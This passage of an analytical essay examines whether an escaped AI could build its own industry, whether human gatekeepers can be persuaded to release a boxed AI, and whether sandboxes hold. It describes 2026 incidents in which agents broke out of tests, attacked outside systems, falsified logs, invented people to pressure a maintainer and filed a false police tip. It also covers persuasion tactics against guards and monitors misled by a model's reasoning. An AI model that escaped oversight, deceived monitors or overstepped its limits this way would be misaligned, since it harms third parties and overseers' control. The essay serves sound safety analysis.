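Nobody has built a general-purpose machine that can make copies of itself from raw materials, but living cells do it constantly. Yudkowsky compares the first crude machine in his scenario to a ribosome, the part of a cell that reads genetic instructions and assembles proteins. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can follow instructions to build other molecular machines at ordinary temperatures, with cheap ingredients and without a factory or staff.

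Cells can also multiply quickly. A common gut bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can divide every twenty minutes in good conditions. With unlimited food and room, one bacterium would become a little over a tonne of bacteria after sixty doublings, which would take twenty hours. Real bacteria run out of food long before that, but the calculation shows why someone might think an AI could go from a test tube to an industry in days. Its machines would make more machines, so it wouldn't need to hire more workers as its industry grew.

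The existence of cells is good evidence that self-copying machines are possible, but weaker evidence that an AI could soon have the machines it would need. A bacterium makes more bacteria, whereas an AI would need machines that make chips, motors and power plants. Yudkowsky himself describes cells as "not programmable". Evolution also took an enormous amount of trial and error to produce cells, and their existence doesn't show that a designer could do without it. Nor does it show that protein machines could build the harder and faster machines that Drexler imagined. A later section covers these disputes.

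### How people overtook other animals

People dominate the Earth even though their brains are not very different from those of other apes. Yudkowsky notes that a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and its prefrontal cortex about six times. Bostrom attributes this dominance to a slightly expanded set of mental abilities, which let people pass on culture more efficiently and build up knowledge over generations. The argument from history is that if such a small change made so much difference, a mind far beyond ours might gain power over us just as decisively, and we would have as much trouble imagining its methods as a wolf has understanding a gun.

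*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that Bostrom has picked the one increase in brain size that supports his case. Brains grew much more before humans appeared, without giving any animal comparable power. Davis asks whether a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. An elephant's brain is vastly larger than a mouse's, but elephants have no technology that threatens mice.

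One commenter on the same post pointed out that people today are hardly more intelligent than people were 20,000 years ago but can do enormously more. On this view, power comes from accumulated knowledge and tools. Another replied that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. The two points are compatible, because intelligence gave people an early advantage, and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge and tools then let them build factories and aircraft.

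An escaped AI could skip much of that accumulation by reading the great deal of human knowledge that people have written down. It would still need mines and machine tools, so it would have to use ours or build its own. Humans relied for thousands of years on horses and oxen, which didn't understand what their work was for, and stopped needing most of them once they had engines. Yudkowsky and Bostrom expect an AI to rely on people in the same way at first, but to have machines that could replace them within weeks.

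## The case that an escaped AI would depend on many people

Yudkowsky and Bostrom expect an escaped AI to need people for only weeks. Their critics think it would depend on much of the economy for years, because turning a design into a machine takes many specialists, and the AI's intelligence wouldn't make most of them work faster.

### The objections of 1998

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued that real systems always contain a "resistive term", because nothing works perfectly and power and support fail. He added that minds that raced ahead of humanity would have to protect their supplies from the people they had left behind, who might be outraged. Their thinking could go beyond our understanding, but "commanding PHYSICAL power" would depend on dealing with the rest of us.

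Vinge disputed only that last point. He thought it plausible that such minds would soon have an infrastructure of their own. He didn't estimate how soon, and much of the later argument is about that.

Max More, who expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", argued that a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to change the world, and that it would mostly have to work at their pace. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly rose, because they first had to reorganize around the machines.

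Suppose a chip factory takes six months to design and thirty months to build, equip and test. An AI that finished the design in an afternoon would still have to wait thirty months for the factory. It might shorten that wait with better planning, but only as far as the builders and equipment makers could keep up.

More allowed one large exception: physical change could be fast if full nanotechnology and robotics arrived before the superintelligence. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to invent the nanotechnology itself, so the two disagree mainly about how long that would take. More also assumed that superintelligences would join the economy, and thought they would most likely come from combining people with machines. He wasn't considering one that was hiding from its makers.

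The economist Robin Hanson argued that cheaper thinking lowers the cost of some kinds of production once, so the economy jumps once and doesn't necessarily grow faster afterwards. When Hal Finney, another member of the Extropians list, suggested that laboratories might soon produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could carry out.

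### Three claims about needing people

The statement that an AI would "need people" can combine three claims:

- The AI needs physical work done.
- Only people can do that work.
- People could knowingly refuse to do it.

Everyone in this debate agrees that an escaped AI would need physical work done. Even the mail-order scenario needs a laboratory and a courier. Whether the work requires people depends on what machines exist, so most jobs might need people on the day of the escape but not twenty years later. To stop the AI by refusing to work, people would have to know they were working for it, be able to afford to quit, and be able to act together.

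In Benford's scenario, an outraged humanity would know about the escaped AI and could refuse to work for it. Most economic arguments since then have been about whether anything other than people could do the work.

### Why one project rarely outgrows the economy

*Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999) argues that the worldwide division of labour made people rich, and that people who think about the future expect too much autarky, or economic self-sufficiency. They imagine self-sufficient space colonies, though a colony in Antarctica would be easier and hardly anyone wants to build one. They also imagine factories that make everything on the spot, or a small group whose technology suddenly outgrows everyone else's. Hanson wrote that isolated groups become more capable over time, but connected groups do too, and stay far ahead.

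Hanson developed this argument in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and then led a team that tried it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had a long lead in perhaps the most powerful technology of the century, and his tools were meant to improve his own team's work. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

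Yudkowsky agreed about Engelbart, because Engelbart's team depended on other people for chips, electricity and most of its new ideas. If a project creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making its own work 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5%. If it created 80%, the same improvement would speed it up by 40%. But Yudkowsky expects an AI to do nearly all of its own research and programming, and eventually its manufacturing too, so its improvements would build on each other.

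In Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's view, a single AI would go from unimportance to world domination in about a week. Hanson put that at sixty doublings of its capability, or one every 2.8 hours, whereas the world economy takes roughly twenty years to double. He thought such a rise had hardly any precedent. By his count, only three events in the last few million years suddenly and lastingly raised the growth rate: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains from each spread more evenly than the gains from the one before, and he attributed all three mainly to better ways of sharing innovations.

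Yudkowsky answered that the AI might take years to reach the critical point, and later added that his argument would still work if the rapid growth took two years. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secret for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of.

Three events are a small sample, and Hanson himself called the evidence from them weak. His argument is also mainly against the idea that one AI could become superintelligent far ahead of everyone else, and anyone who assumes that a superintelligence has already escaped has granted Yudkowsky that idea. The assumption leaves open Hanson's view that ability comes mostly from a huge stock of specific knowledge and much less from clever mental design. Today's AIs learn much of that knowledge from text, but they can't learn all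 of it that way because some skills exist only in the people who practise them, which a later section covers.

### The argument about factories

When the debate turned to manufacturing on 2 December 2008, Hanson objected to the assumption that future factories would be small and local. In plants that process bulk materials, output rises roughly with the volume of the equipment, while cost rises with its surface area. A plant with a thousandth of the output therefore costs about a hundredth as much, which makes its equipment costs per unit ten times as high. An AI that hid its industry in a shed would have this disadvantage against full-scale factories elsewhere. Hanson added that manufacturers use a lot of expensive, intelligent labour because they don't know how to automate it, and that they often don't really know how they achieve their quality.

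Hanson then told Yudkowsky that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it would be for an AI to build what it needs unnoticed. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with somewhat better social skills than people could cover almost anything with excuses or bribes. Laboratories already ordered proteins from outside suppliers, and he didn't think a smart AI's order would raise an alarm. Hanson said that taking over the world might require more than a few mail-order proteins. Yudkowsky asked why, since ribosomes are fairly general molecular factories and can copy themselves.

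In his last reply, Hanson said this assumed extreme intelligence. He argued that a week-old box whose only visible act was to order some proteins would have to know how to turn them into a small industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. Yudkowsky's next comment in the published exchange is about how much computing power a mind needs.

Neither man settled the matter. The rule about volume and surface area is based on tanks and pipes, and may not hold for machines the size of molecules. The excuses and bribes Yudkowsky describes would help an AI avoid attention but wouldn't make a small factory efficient.

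Yudkowsky had conceded more than this a few days earlier in *Total Nano Domination*, one of his posts in the debate. He wrote that machines can be partly self-copying. A factory might make 25%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need an expensive computer chip from outside. If the 99% is measured by value, each dollar of imported parts is enough for a hundred dollars of new machinery. An AI with such a factory would need far fewer outside workers than an ordinary manufacturer, but it couldn't build another complete machine if its supplier stopped selling it chips.

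In *Social Implications of Nanotech*, a 2003 mailing-list post, Hanson accepted that a plant able to copy itself within a year could give whoever built it first a large and sudden advantage. The size of the advantage would depend on what production cost just before the plant was built, and its suddenness would depend on how quickly the plant could copy itself. So both men think self-copying factories would have enormous effects, but Hanson doubts that one project would get them long before everyone else.

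They also agreed that automation would probably increase gradually. Yudkowsky imagined operators looking after larger and larger systems until some had no operators at all. Hanson pointed out that automated production needn't all happen in one place, since different groups could each automate one stage and ship parts to one another. Labour would then still be divided among many groups, though machines might be doing the work.

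A commenter on *Seq Rerun Dreams of Autarky*, a LessWrong page for rereading Hanson's post, objected that an AI that needed many specialists could copy itself more easily than it could train slow humans, and that "interdependence" wouldn't help people who weren't part of it. This objection is strong for mental work, since a thousand copies could study a thousand subjects. But copies of a program can't weld a pipe, so an AI would still need people or robots for physical work.

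### Modern knowledge in ancient Rome

Someone in an online discussion of AI risk doubted that a hundred leading scientists and military strategists, sent back in time, could easily destroy the Roman Empire. Even if each had a machine gun, they would run out of ammunition and the Romans would adapt. In this analogy, the hundred people stand for the resources an AI starts with, their modern knowledge for what it can work out by thinking, and the machine guns for its computer. Knowing how a machine gun works wouldn't help them much, because Rome had no industry that could make another. One person with the same knowledge would be even weaker.

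Another participant replied that the visitors should include people with different skills. Charismatic ones could start a new religion, healers could win trust, and diplomats could bribe important Romans. Managers could organize the production of weapons and generators, and teachers could educate the tribes that joined them. The visitors would avoid battle, turn Rome's allies against it and ruin its economy, perhaps over five or ten years. The first participant complained that this only replaced "technological magic" with "social magic", and that an AI needs resources before it can acquire more.

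The reply shows how a few people might defeat an empire, but they would do it by recruiting thousands of converts and workers. Most of these recruits would know whom they served, so the plan could fail if they changed their minds. The reply therefore supports the view that knowledge alone isn't enough.

An AI that escaped today would have an advantage over the visitors in the Roman example. The visitors know about an industry that doesn't exist yet, whereas the AI could buy from working chip factories, machine tool makers and courier companies. The Roman example is a better guide to technology far beyond ours, which nobody yet has the tools to make.

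Yudkowsky used a similar example in *Total Nano Domination*. He guessed that a modern computer sent back to 1950 with much of today's software wouldn't let even the Soviet Union take over the world, because computing power comes from a whole chain of chip factories. He thought a future nanofactory with a library of designs might be enough, because it could make copies of itself. He and Hanson agree that knowledge is far less powerful without the industry to use it.

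### Power through adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a modern version of More's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They divide technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. The legal review site Jotwell illustrates these stages with a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and the long effort to persuade law firms to use the tool.

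Each stage can delay the next. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, describes a big gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it will be useful. *AI as Normal Technology* also distinguishes capability (what an AI can do) from power (what it is in a position to do). As *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains, people who worry about superintelligence assume that capability leads almost automatically to power. Narayanan and Kapoor don't, and they look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation.

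An escaped AI doesn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it. A hospital may take years to approve a system, sign a contract and train its staff, which helps explain why a company's AI doesn't transform hospitals the year it passes a medical exam. An AI using a stolen password skips all three steps. It can also make money without a licence, as fraudsters do.

Adoption would be slow even if nobody needed permission, because someone has to build the new equipment, install it and discover what goes wrong in daily use. Drug cartels ignore the law and have plenty of money, but they still need growers, chemists and drivers. An escaped AI trying to make a new kind of chip would face the same construction delays as a lawful company, and would also have to hide its work.

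Slow adoption also protects people only as long as it stays slow. *AI is not normal technology* objects that even if the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, this doesn't make it like earlier technologies. Once companies have connected AIs to their factories, warehouses and bank accounts, an escaped AI may already have much of the access it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for an escape in the near future and for work that nobody has yet automated.

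### Whether people could refuse

The division of labour Hanson describes makes an AI dependent on strangers, but they are also easy to hire because of it. A machine shop quotes a price for a part without asking what the customer plans to do with it, so an AI with money could get help from thousands of firms.

People might detect an escaped AI from the pattern of its orders. In the comments on his manufacturing post, Hanson noted that if only three shipyards could build the best ships, they would be much easier to monitor than thousands of yards. James Miller, an economist who also contributed to the debate, replied that large yards could make secrets easier to keep. A secret fleet that required a third of the industry's capacity would involve the managers of one large yard or of a thousand small ones, any of whom might talk. Big factories therefore make discovery easier if governments inspect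 them, but many small ones may be better if discovery depends on an employee speaking up.

Refusing to help the AI might be expensive even for people who knew about it, because they rely on the same suppliers as it does. A participant in the discussion that produced the Roman example doubted that anyone could persuade the world to disrupt its whole economy to remove an AI that had made no convincing threat. The amount of disruption would depend largely on whether suppliers could tell which customers were working for the AI. Unless a chipmaker could identify the AI's orders and turn down only those, it would have to stop selling chips to everyone to cut the AI off.

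## Whether human guards could be talked round

Fabulich's main objection to limiting an AI's resources was that the AI would talk its owners into freeing it. Many people on the mailing lists found this hard to believe, since a guard can always say no. In 2002 Yudkowsky began offering to test them.

### The games of 2002

*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes the first two games in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI over private text chat and an opponent played the gatekeeper. The gatekeepers were Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. They agreed to talk for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay Russell $10, or McFadzean $20, if the AI was still in the box at the end. Both let it out, although each had said he couldn't imagine anything an AI could say that would make him release it.

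These games had only two agreed rules, the minimum time and secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote a full set of rules after the second game, and says he had followed the ones for the AI player in both games. Some of the rules make the AI player's job harder than a real AI's would be, and others make it easier.

| Rule | Difference from a real boxed AI |
|---|---|
| The AI player can't offer or threaten anything outside the game | Harder: a real AI could bribe or blackmail its guard |
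| Only a knowing, voluntary release counts | Harder: a real AI could escape by a trick, or through a machine it had designed |
| The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason, or step out of character | Harder: a real guard has no character to step out of |
| The gatekeeper has to keep talking until time is up | Easier: a real guard could walk away |
| The AI player decides how every test turns out | Easier: a real guard could try out the cancer cure |
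| One gatekeeper has the power and the right to release, and can't consult anyone | Easier: a laboratory could require several people to agree |

The games were meant only to answer people who repeatedly told Yudkowsky that they would keep an AI contained until it convinced them it was friendly, and that nothing it said could convince them against their will. One confident gatekeeper giving in is enough to show that such confidence can be mistaken, but showing how often guards would give in takes much more evidence.

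The players may reveal only the result. Yudkowsky explained that people who read the transcripts would say they wouldn't have fallen for it. He had a point, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from finding out why the gatekeepers gave in. Yudkowsky has said only that he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way". *AI-box experiment*, a page on a wiki hostile to Yudkowsky, lists one argument that would work only in a game: a win for the AI would get people to take the danger seriously. A gatekeeper who let the AI out for that reason might still guard a real one well.

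Faking the games, as some readers have suspected Yudkowsky of doing, would require an accomplice, because the gatekeeper announces the result. Yudkowsky also later reported two defeats. Less seriously, the accounts differ on who staked the $20. Under the 2002 rules it was Yudkowsky, but in a footnote to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* he describes it as his opponent's stake.

### Higher stakes and other players

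In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky says that people then began offering him up to $5,000 if he could persuade them. They seemed curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose the money and played three more games. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped, because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

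Yudkowsky therefore won three of the five games. The gatekeepers had volunteered, so the games weren't a random sample. Even if they had been, the results would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later said he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He also said he would bet against Yudkowsky beating anyone with a serious reason to win. Russell Wallace, a gatekeeper who won, said he had treated release as a serious question, but "at no point was I on the verge of doing it".

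The defeats suggest that people resist better when they have something to lose by giving in, and a real guard would have far more to lose than $5,000. But a gatekeeper in the bet has a reason to refuse even if he comes to believe that the imaginary world would be better off with the AI free, because he would still lose his money. A real guard who believed the same thing would have a strong reason to free it.

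Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games, the largest series on record. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing*, he approached his subjects himself and set no time limit, and many but not all of them let him out. Unlike Yudkowsky's opponents, his hadn't volunteered, which makes his games better evidence in that respect, but the lack of a time limit weakens them because he could keep going for as long as anyone would listen.

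Later players have had mixed results. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, after earlier losses as the AI. A gatekeeper who had beaten him came away less confident. He had assumed he couldn't lose because he couldn't think of an argument that would persuade him, and he now considered that a very bad way to estimate the odds. The gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* had little reason to hold out, because the two players lived together and had no money at stake.

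The published reports probably overstate how often the AI wins, because players may not bother to report a dull game in which the gatekeeper said no for two hours. The gatekeeper in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* won, found the game uninteresting and didn't write a summary.

### Controlled studies of persuasion

Experiments with real AIs have comparison groups and much larger samples. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. When they combined the methods that worked best, the AI moved opinions by an average of about 16 points on a hundred-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed with its position at the start. Between a third and a half of a conversation's effect remained a month later.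 The AI persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of factual claims, and tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The methods that made it more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

Schoenegger and colleagues tested behaviour as well as opinion in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). Their 1,242 participants earned money for correct answers in a quiz while a person or an AI tried to steer them towards a particular answer. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding. Participants chose the answer the AI argued for about 68% of the time, against 60% for the human persuaders. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 46% and 35%. The AI was therefore better than paid humans at getting people to act against their own interests, although the participants believed they were choosing the right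 answer.

Conversation can also weaken some strongly held beliefs. In a 2024 study, Costello and colleagues had about 2,200 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and their belief fell by about 20% on average. Nieman Lab quotes a conversation with someone who thought aliens had appeared at a Miami shopping mall. The chatbot said it appreciated the person's perspective, then discussed why so many police might respond to a fight among teenagers.

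These studies can separate the effect of the argument from the effect of simply having a conversation. Walter (2026), for example, compared a chatbot designed to reduce political polarization with a neutral chatbot in one experiment, and with human persuaders and a fixed text in another. Nobody has done the same for the box games, so we can't tell how many gatekeepers would have given in to an AI player who kept them talking without a good argument.

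### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

A guard would need to change their mind much more than these participants did. Suppose a guard rates the case for releasing an AI at 5 out of 100. A shift of 16 points, large by the standards of the political study, raises the rating to 21, and the guard still refuses to release it. The participants also had no training, no orders and no colleagues watching, and faced no punishment for agreeing with the AI.

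But an average is a poor guide to the risk, because the AI needs only one success. If each daily session had an independent 1% chance of ending in release, the chance of a release within a year would be about 97%. The AIs in these experiments were also much weaker than the best AIs of late 2026, let alone a superintelligence, and most participants talked to them for only minutes, while a guard might talk to a contained AI for months.

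*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* uses prisons as evidence that human guards can resist persuasion. Prison guards seldom let inmates go, even inmates much cleverer than they are, so the post concludes that the gatekeepers in the games were weak opponents. A commenter replied that most prisoners have little to offer, and that a guard who frees one will almost certainly get caught. An AI could promise far more than a prisoner can, though its guard might face arrest too.

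Prisons also show how trained staff can fail. In April 2022 Vicky White, a senior officer at a county jail in Alabama with an excellent record, walked out with a prisoner who was awaiting trial for murder. They had been in a relationship for about two years, and a two-hour argument might never have persuaded her. The jail's rules required two deputies to escort him, but White told her staff that she was taking him to court alone, and nobody stopped her.

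Working with an AI has led at least one employee to break his employer's rules. The *Washington Post* reported in June 2022 that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was testing the company's LaMDA chatbot for hateful language, had become convinced that it was sentient. He published their conversations and brought in a lawyer to represent it, and Google dismissed him for breaching confidentiality. Lemoine didn't release LaMDA, and most experts thought he was wrong to call it sentient. But his case shows that someone testing an AI can come to see himself as its defender, even when the AI is fairly weak.

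An AI might also get round a guard by distorting what the guard remembers. Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a study in which people watched footage of a robbery and then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One was about where the robbers had dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot. A chatbot that agreed with people's mistaken answers gave them significantly more false memories than an ordinary survey did, after only 10 to 20 minutes. Guards who had to remember what an AI had promised, or what their supervisor had authorized, would be safer with a written log that the AI couldn't alter.

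### A public that wants the AI freed

Pressure to release an AI could also come from outside the laboratory. In a 2001 discussion of AI jails, one participant imagined a boxed superintelligence that is always kind and never asks to leave. It gives its first visitor stock tips that make him a billionaire, and the next advice that saves her marriage. Others receive a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, spiritual insights and a pill that cures schizophrenia. The billionaire soon offers five billion dollars to have the AI run a fund, and followers of the visitor who received the spiritual insights hold a vigil on the lawn. Even if the owner refuses to release the AI, the board of directors, the government or an employee with a backup tape might do so.

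Everyone in this story has good evidence that the AI is useful, and their only mistake is to treat that as evidence that it is safe. The AI doesn't have to win an argument with any of them.

People have already pressured companies over AIs they were attached to. In February 2023 the company behind the companion app Replika removed the app's erotic role-play. Users described something close to bereavement, and the next month the company restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model with a particularly warm manner, and some users said they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

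These users were asking to keep a product, and few of them wanted an AI to run without any control. Giving in was also easy, because both companies were restoring something they had offered the week or month before. A government that believed release could kill millions should be harder to persuade, and OpenAI's final decision shows that a company can refuse once the protesters are a small share of its customers. The pressure would be most dangerous if the AI was very useful and people still disagreed about its risks. A laboratory could reduce the pressure by letting few people talk to the AI, but then only those few would benefit from it.

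### Several guards, fewer keys and shorter shifts

Anders Sandberg, who later wrote academic work about oracles, suggested in July 2002 that a committee should play the gatekeeper. How much a committee helps depends on whether all its members must agree to release the AI or any one of them can do it alone. Suppose an AI has a one-in-ten chance of persuading each of three guards, independently of the others. If all three have to turn a key, its chance of getting out is one in a thousand. If any one of them can open the door, it is about 27%. The first figure is probably too low, since guards, like layers of software, can share a weakness, and the first to give in can lobby the others. Yudkowsky proposed a variant of the game in which the AI can speak privately to any committee member, who can then lie to the others about what it said, but he didn't have time to run it.

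A second remedy is to ensure that whoever talks to the AI can't release it, just as psychologists interview prisoners without being able to unlock their cells. Byzantine Laser, in *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on a role-playing game's forum, would give control of the computers and their outside links to people who have little or no contact with the AI. This is a better safeguard than choosing strong-willed guards, because the AI would have to persuade the people able to free it through a liaison, without addressing them directly. Its main weakness, as another participant pointed out, is that the liaison could still run or build what the AI had designed, as Alice does. The same participant suggested sending the AI's answers to someone other than the person who asked the questions, so that more people see them before anyone acts.

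Short shifts limit how much time the AI has with any one person, which should help against slow attachments like the one in Alabama, but not against an AI that can make its case in an hour. They also require more guards. If one person in a hundred is open to persuasion, a team of five has about a 5% chance of including such a person, and a team of fifty about 40%. Short shifts therefore work best with a small team that takes long breaks, and with logs where each guard can read what the AI told the others.

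*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* would choose guards with simple, firm morals, or prison guards and spies trained not to change their minds, over AI safety researchers who enjoy following a strange argument to its conclusion. Such guards would probably do well in a box game, but they would be bad at judging whether an AI had become safe to release. Somebody else would have to make that decision, preferably from tests rather than from anything the AI says about itself.

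A laboratory could go further and forbid release altogether, as a sentence of life without parole does. The guards would then have nothing to decide and little reason to listen to arguments for release. But the owners could still repeal the rule, so anyone who wanted the AI freed would try to persuade them instead.

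## Whether computer barriers hold, and whether an escaped program survives

Even a guard whom nobody can persuade to let the AI out depends on other people getting the software and network settings right. In 2026 several organisations discovered that theirs were wrong. The AI agents involved were far from superintelligent, so a barrier that failed to contain them would not contain a system much better at finding flaws.

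### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a secret string as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but within days hundreds of them were jointly attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had left their test environment through a previously unknown flaw, according to Fortune (2026).

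The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and records. The trouble mostly began with agents whose tasks were impossible because the flaw they had to use didn't let anyone in, which the test's writers hadn't realised. These agents looked for ways to cheat, noticed other agents alongside them and began to leave messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

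Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so the agents could have just handed in their flags. This is a problem for designs that try to leave an AI with nothing to gain from escaping, because OpenAI's agents had nothing to gain but believed they did.

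The case also bears on proposals, such as Drexler's and Negozio's, that rely on AIs to keep one another honest. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started. Over 90% joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was outside their task. Some gave up their own chance of success to run experiments that would help the others. The agents came from a handful of models and shared a problem, so they had more reason to cooperate than very different AIs would. Still, nobody had designed them to cooperate, and they organised a division of labour within about a day.

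Babcock and colleagues wanted a container to stop an AI from altering its own logs. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 records that METR examined contained falsified actions. All the falsifications it found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones, partly because it had to delegate much of the large volume of reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems.

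### Agents on the open internet

The attack prompted Anthropic, which makes Claude, to check 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems. A wider search in August found a fourth, from January, and Anthropic published an assessment of all four in September. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner, which had told Claude it had no internet access but had left it connected by mistake.

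In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then entered a real security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated, despite much evidence to the contrary. When Anthropic reran the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model did stop its attack once it realised its target was real, but reruns suggested that this was luck.

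Anthropic also tested new monitors on the old records. One that could block actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the systems were simulated. So a model's reasoning can mislead an automatic monitor too, even when the model isn't addressing it.

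The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in late July. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) traces to nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. None of the agents tried to break out of AISI's sandbox, the isolated space in which they ran, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

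In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, including running commands on other people's servers, accessing data that websites had restricted, and submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company attributed most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction that keeps it from finishing a task.

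One case shows how long a small failure can go unnoticed. On 18 July a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted an invented sighting through the tip form. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms. The tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, nearly three months later. The police called what they described as a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

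### Leaving a way out on purpose

Developers can also measure how often a model leaves its sandbox when it has the chance. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and reported that it was less prone to escape in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

That may mean developers can train some of this behaviour away. But a model that is less inclined to leave isn't necessarily less able to, and even a low rate matters when many agents run at once. If one agent in a hundred took a chance to leave, about 100 would do so in a run of 10,000. And on OpenAI's message board, one agent's first post eventually drew in more than a thousand others.

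In some tests, models still take harmful actions at high rates. When Anthropic recreated the situation in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. In a separate set of Mythos 5.2 audits, 43% of the records showed internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Until somebody measures that, sandbox tests could understate how often a model would leave the sandbox if it thought nobody was watching.

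### Careless engineering or commercial pressure

Most of these incidents are consistent with the view that the engineering was careless and that better engineering would have held. Anthropic believes that its four break-ins would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company searched recent runs inside its own sandbox software and found no model that had broken through the boundary. Models had used several wrong settings, but had not compromised anything outside.

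The OpenAI case fits less well, since engineers can't repair a flaw nobody knows about. But they can add another barrier behind the flawed one, as Babcock and colleagues recommended, and watch for anything that gets through. Watching would have helped here too, because OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for days before Hugging Face cut off their access.

Vinge, Yudkowsky and Soares would give a more pessimistic reading, that companies in a race will always build barriers with faults like these because sound ones take too much time and make the AI too much less useful. The companies' response gives this some support. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have slowed some releases and paused some training, but that "neither is stopping."

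AISI doesn't fit this reading, though, because it sells nothing and still left its agents' internet access open. It wanted them to be able to download tools, and to see what they could do in realistic conditions. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. People are tempted to connect an AI because they want to get something out of it. Competition strengthens that temptation, but a single government laboratory with no rivals would feel it too.

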